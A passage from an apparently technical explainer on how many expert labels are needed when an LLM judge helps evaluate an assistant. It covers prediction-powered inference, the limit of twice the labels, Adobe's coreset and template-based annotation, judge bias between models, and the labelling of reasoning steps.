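The correction performs worst because it magnifies any error in the estimated specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than this correction in large samples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction, but finds it more precise than human labels alone only for certain combinations of judge quality and true accuracy.

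A team can use a small pilot to estimate the correlation between the judge's scores and human labels before choosing a method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests using a judge only if *ρ*² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63). In its simulations, a judge of that quality made each human label about as informative as 1.5 labels without a judge.

### The limit of twice the labels

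Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the assistant can't cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many conversations it scores.

Let *b* be the share of the assistant's answers that are right, and *A* the share of verdicts on which the judge agrees with the ground truth. The theorem says that

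if 0.5 ≤ *A* ≤ *b*, then *ρ*² ≤ 0.5

An expert label combined with a judge is then worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 expert labels used alone. This limit applies to the laptop maker because its judge agrees with experts 94.6% of the time, less often than its assistant is right (97%). As assistants improve, judges need higher agreement with experts to avoid it.

The proof assumes that the true scores and the judge's verdicts are binary (right or wrong), that experts label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. It also assumes that the method uses only the scores, not the content of the questions. Comparing *A* with *b* as measures of ability further assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as giving one.

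Dorner and colleagues also measured the savings in practice, using leading models of 2024 to judge answers to MMLU questions and GPT-4 to judge pairs of replies in MT-Bench. The savings stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They were often far smaller, especially on MMLU. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, but they were still below a factor of two when the assistant was stronger than the judge.

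A team can exceed the limit if one of the assumptions doesn't hold. For example, the judge may have an easier task than the assistant because it is given the correct order record, which the assistant had to find. Under a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the assistant could make each label worth up to four.

Instead of sampling at random, the team can also have experts read a larger share of the flagged conversations. In the laptop maker's case, the best split is about 140 flagged conversations and 310 cleared ones. The team then averages the two groups' error rates, weighting each by the group's share of all conversations. This takes about 450 labels, compared with 1,120 for a random sample without a judge. The calculation is optimistic, though, because the expected number of errors among the 310 cleared conversations is only two, and one more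 or fewer would noticeably change the estimate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats the problem as this kind of two-stage survey and gives formulas for choosing the number of judge and expert ratings in advance.

Another approach is to accept a small bias in return for less random error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) first use the expert labels to find a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. They then look for the failure rate, and the judge error rates within those ranges, that together best explain all the scores. The ranges are 75% credible intervals, so the true values will sometimes lie outside them, which biases the result.

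This method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all replies alike. A version that first grouped replies by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, which makes them useful to a team that can afford only a few dozen, but they are far from large enough to make experts unnecessary.

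### How Adobe chose what to annotate

Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, describe how Adobe's labelling changed as more people used its AI Assistant, which answers marketers' questions about Adobe's Experience Platform software and their own data. Adobe initially put human evaluation ahead of automated metrics because users gave no explicit feedback on 76% of interactions, and about 30% of the feedback came from one person. Public benchmarks also didn't cover the product, and the questions kept changing as customers joined and learned to use it.

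At first, Adobe tried to label nearly every question. This became unsustainable once customers were asking thousands of questions a month, partly because annotators had to know the product well. Adobe then had to choose which conversations the annotators would read.

*Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called coreset sampling. A language model converts each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. An algorithm then picks a small set of conversations and weights them so that the weighted sum of their embeddings is as close as possible to the sum for all conversations. If 50 questions are about how to build a customer segment, one of them can stand for many of the others. The method assumes that the severity of an error is a linear function of the embedding.

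To test it, the team sampled from conversations that people had already annotated and tried to reproduce the share of errors in each severity category:

| Conversations chosen by coreset | Random conversations needed for the same precision | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 20% |
| 200 | 275 | 27% |
| 300 | 415 | 28% |
| 450 | 640 | 30% |

The method saves roughly a full day's work for a trained annotator. Adobe says it also helps find rare, serious problems, but this test measured only how well the sample estimated the overall shares. A fault that appears in two conversations hardly changes those shares, so a sample could estimate them accurately and still miss it. Adobe also has its own experts try to make the assistant fail.

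Every quarter, Adobe pays experts to annotate a new sample of live questions, which it adds to its fixed development set and hidden test set to keep them current. A new feature must do at least as well on the hidden set as the current version. To limit the annotation work, Adobe replays the stored questions and directs annotators to cases where the answer or an internal decision has changed.

Adobe had no past conversations to sample when evaluating the assistant for its 2025 Summit conference. *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company reduced the expert work needed. Data experts wrote one database query for each question template, such as which keynotes a given speaker was giving. A program filled in the names and retrieved the correct facts for 3,000 questions. An LLM judge then checked whether the assistant's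 answers contained those facts, and people reviewed only the 220 answers it couldn't confirm. In another test, people reviewed 276 of 1,500 rewritten questions.

The template method would suit the laptop maker, since one rule can supply the correct warranty date for thousands of machines. But nobody reviewed the 2,780 answers that Adobe's judge accepted. If 1% of them were false passes, the team would have missed about 28 errors. Reading a random sample of the accepted answers would have shown whether false passes were a problem.

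### When the labels come from another version

A team that updates its assistant often will want to reuse its expert labels, but it may not need any to rank the versions if its judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that, with enough questions, such a judge ranks assistants correctly if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for all of them, because a more accurate assistant then has a higher pass rate. With three or more possible scores, the ranking can be impossible to determine without expert labels, even if the judge's error rates are the same for every assistant.

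The condition that a judge has equal error rates across models often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
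|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted PPI with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared labels made the result much worse. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's and 0.75 for the laptop maker's judge. The correction divides by this number, so when it is small, a modest mismatch becomes a large error. PPI with separate labels found the right winner but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on each model before sharing labels between them. Labeling a separate set of the usual size for each of two models doubles the annotation cost, and even the check requires some of the extra labels that sharing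 was meant to avoid.

Judges also save fewer expert labels when a team compares two versions than when it scores one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 20 comparisons between versions of AI agents. On two of its three benchmarks, the gain from using a judge was about half as large for differences as for single scores, and on the third it was smaller still. If a judge made 100 expert labels as informative as 140 for scoring one version, they would be only as informative as about 120 for comparing two. Most of the remaining information comes from tasks that one version passes and the other fails. The paper recommends using judges for cheap screening and getting new expert labels for both versions on the same tasks before an important release.

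### When the labels come from a benchmark

Labels from a fixed benchmark create a different problem because the benchmark's questions may be harder or easier than those customers ask. Suppose the laptop maker's benchmark contains many difficult questions and the assistant gets 20% of them wrong. The judge flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones, which adds up to 20% of all answers. This matches the true error rate, so the judge's average error is zero. If the team used these labels for basic PPI, it would leave the live flagged rate at 7.25%, although only 3% of live answers are wrong.

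The correction for sensitivity and specificity would still give 3%, as long as both rates were the same in live use as on the benchmark. The benchmark can therefore supply labels for that correction but not for PPI, which needs a random sample of the conversations the team wants to measure.

It is hard to check whether the two rates carry over to live use. Experts would need to label about 1,000 correct answers from live conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 95% on the benchmark to 93% in live use. That is nearly as many labels as they would need to measure the live error rate without a judge. CARGO gives no score when no stored question is similar enough, which reduces the mismatch between the benchmark and live use but leaves the unscored conversations out of the estimate.

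Even representative labels may be too few to support a conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a correction that reduced the difference in rates between two test conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The interval around the corrected figure ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the data couldn't show which condition had the higher rate.

### When experts must label the reasoning

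The calculations so far cover only the time an expert needs to decide whether an answer is right. Marking the reasoning takes longer. At the rate assumed above, the expert time for each *Hard2Verify* proof would cost about $150. Most support answers need far less work, but an expert still has to check each claim against the policy and the record.

Labels on many steps also contain less information than their number suggests, because steps in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. The proofs in *Hard2Verify* average 9.3 steps each. If the correlation between steps in the same proof were 0.3, the 1,860 labelled steps would be worth about

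1,860 / (1 + 8.3 × 0.3) ≈ 530

independent steps for estimating how often steps are wrong. To learn how often the assistant reasons badly, a team usually gains more by labelling another conversation than by dividing the same one into smaller steps.

A judge does little to reduce the number of expert labels needed unless it has an expert's rationale. In the medical study described earlier, judges' scores for reasoning correlated with experts' scores at no more than 0.27 without a rationale. Under the PPI formula, a correlation of that size would cut the labels needed by at most 7%. With a rationale, the correlations were 0.68 to 0.87, which would cut the labels needed by 46 to 76%.

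However, PPI also needs the judge's scores on many answers that experts haven't marked, and the judge needs a rationale for each of those questions. Live conversations don't come with rationales. The large saving therefore comes mainly with a fixed benchmark, where a team can reuse the rationales to score each new version of the assistant, or in a case like Adobe's templates, where one rule covers many questions.

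For live conversations, the laptop maker could have experts check the answer in every conversation they read, but mark the reasoning in only a random sample of those with right answers. If they found bad reasoning behind 5 of 100 right answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%. That would show that the problem isn't widespread, but not whether it had doubled since the previous month.
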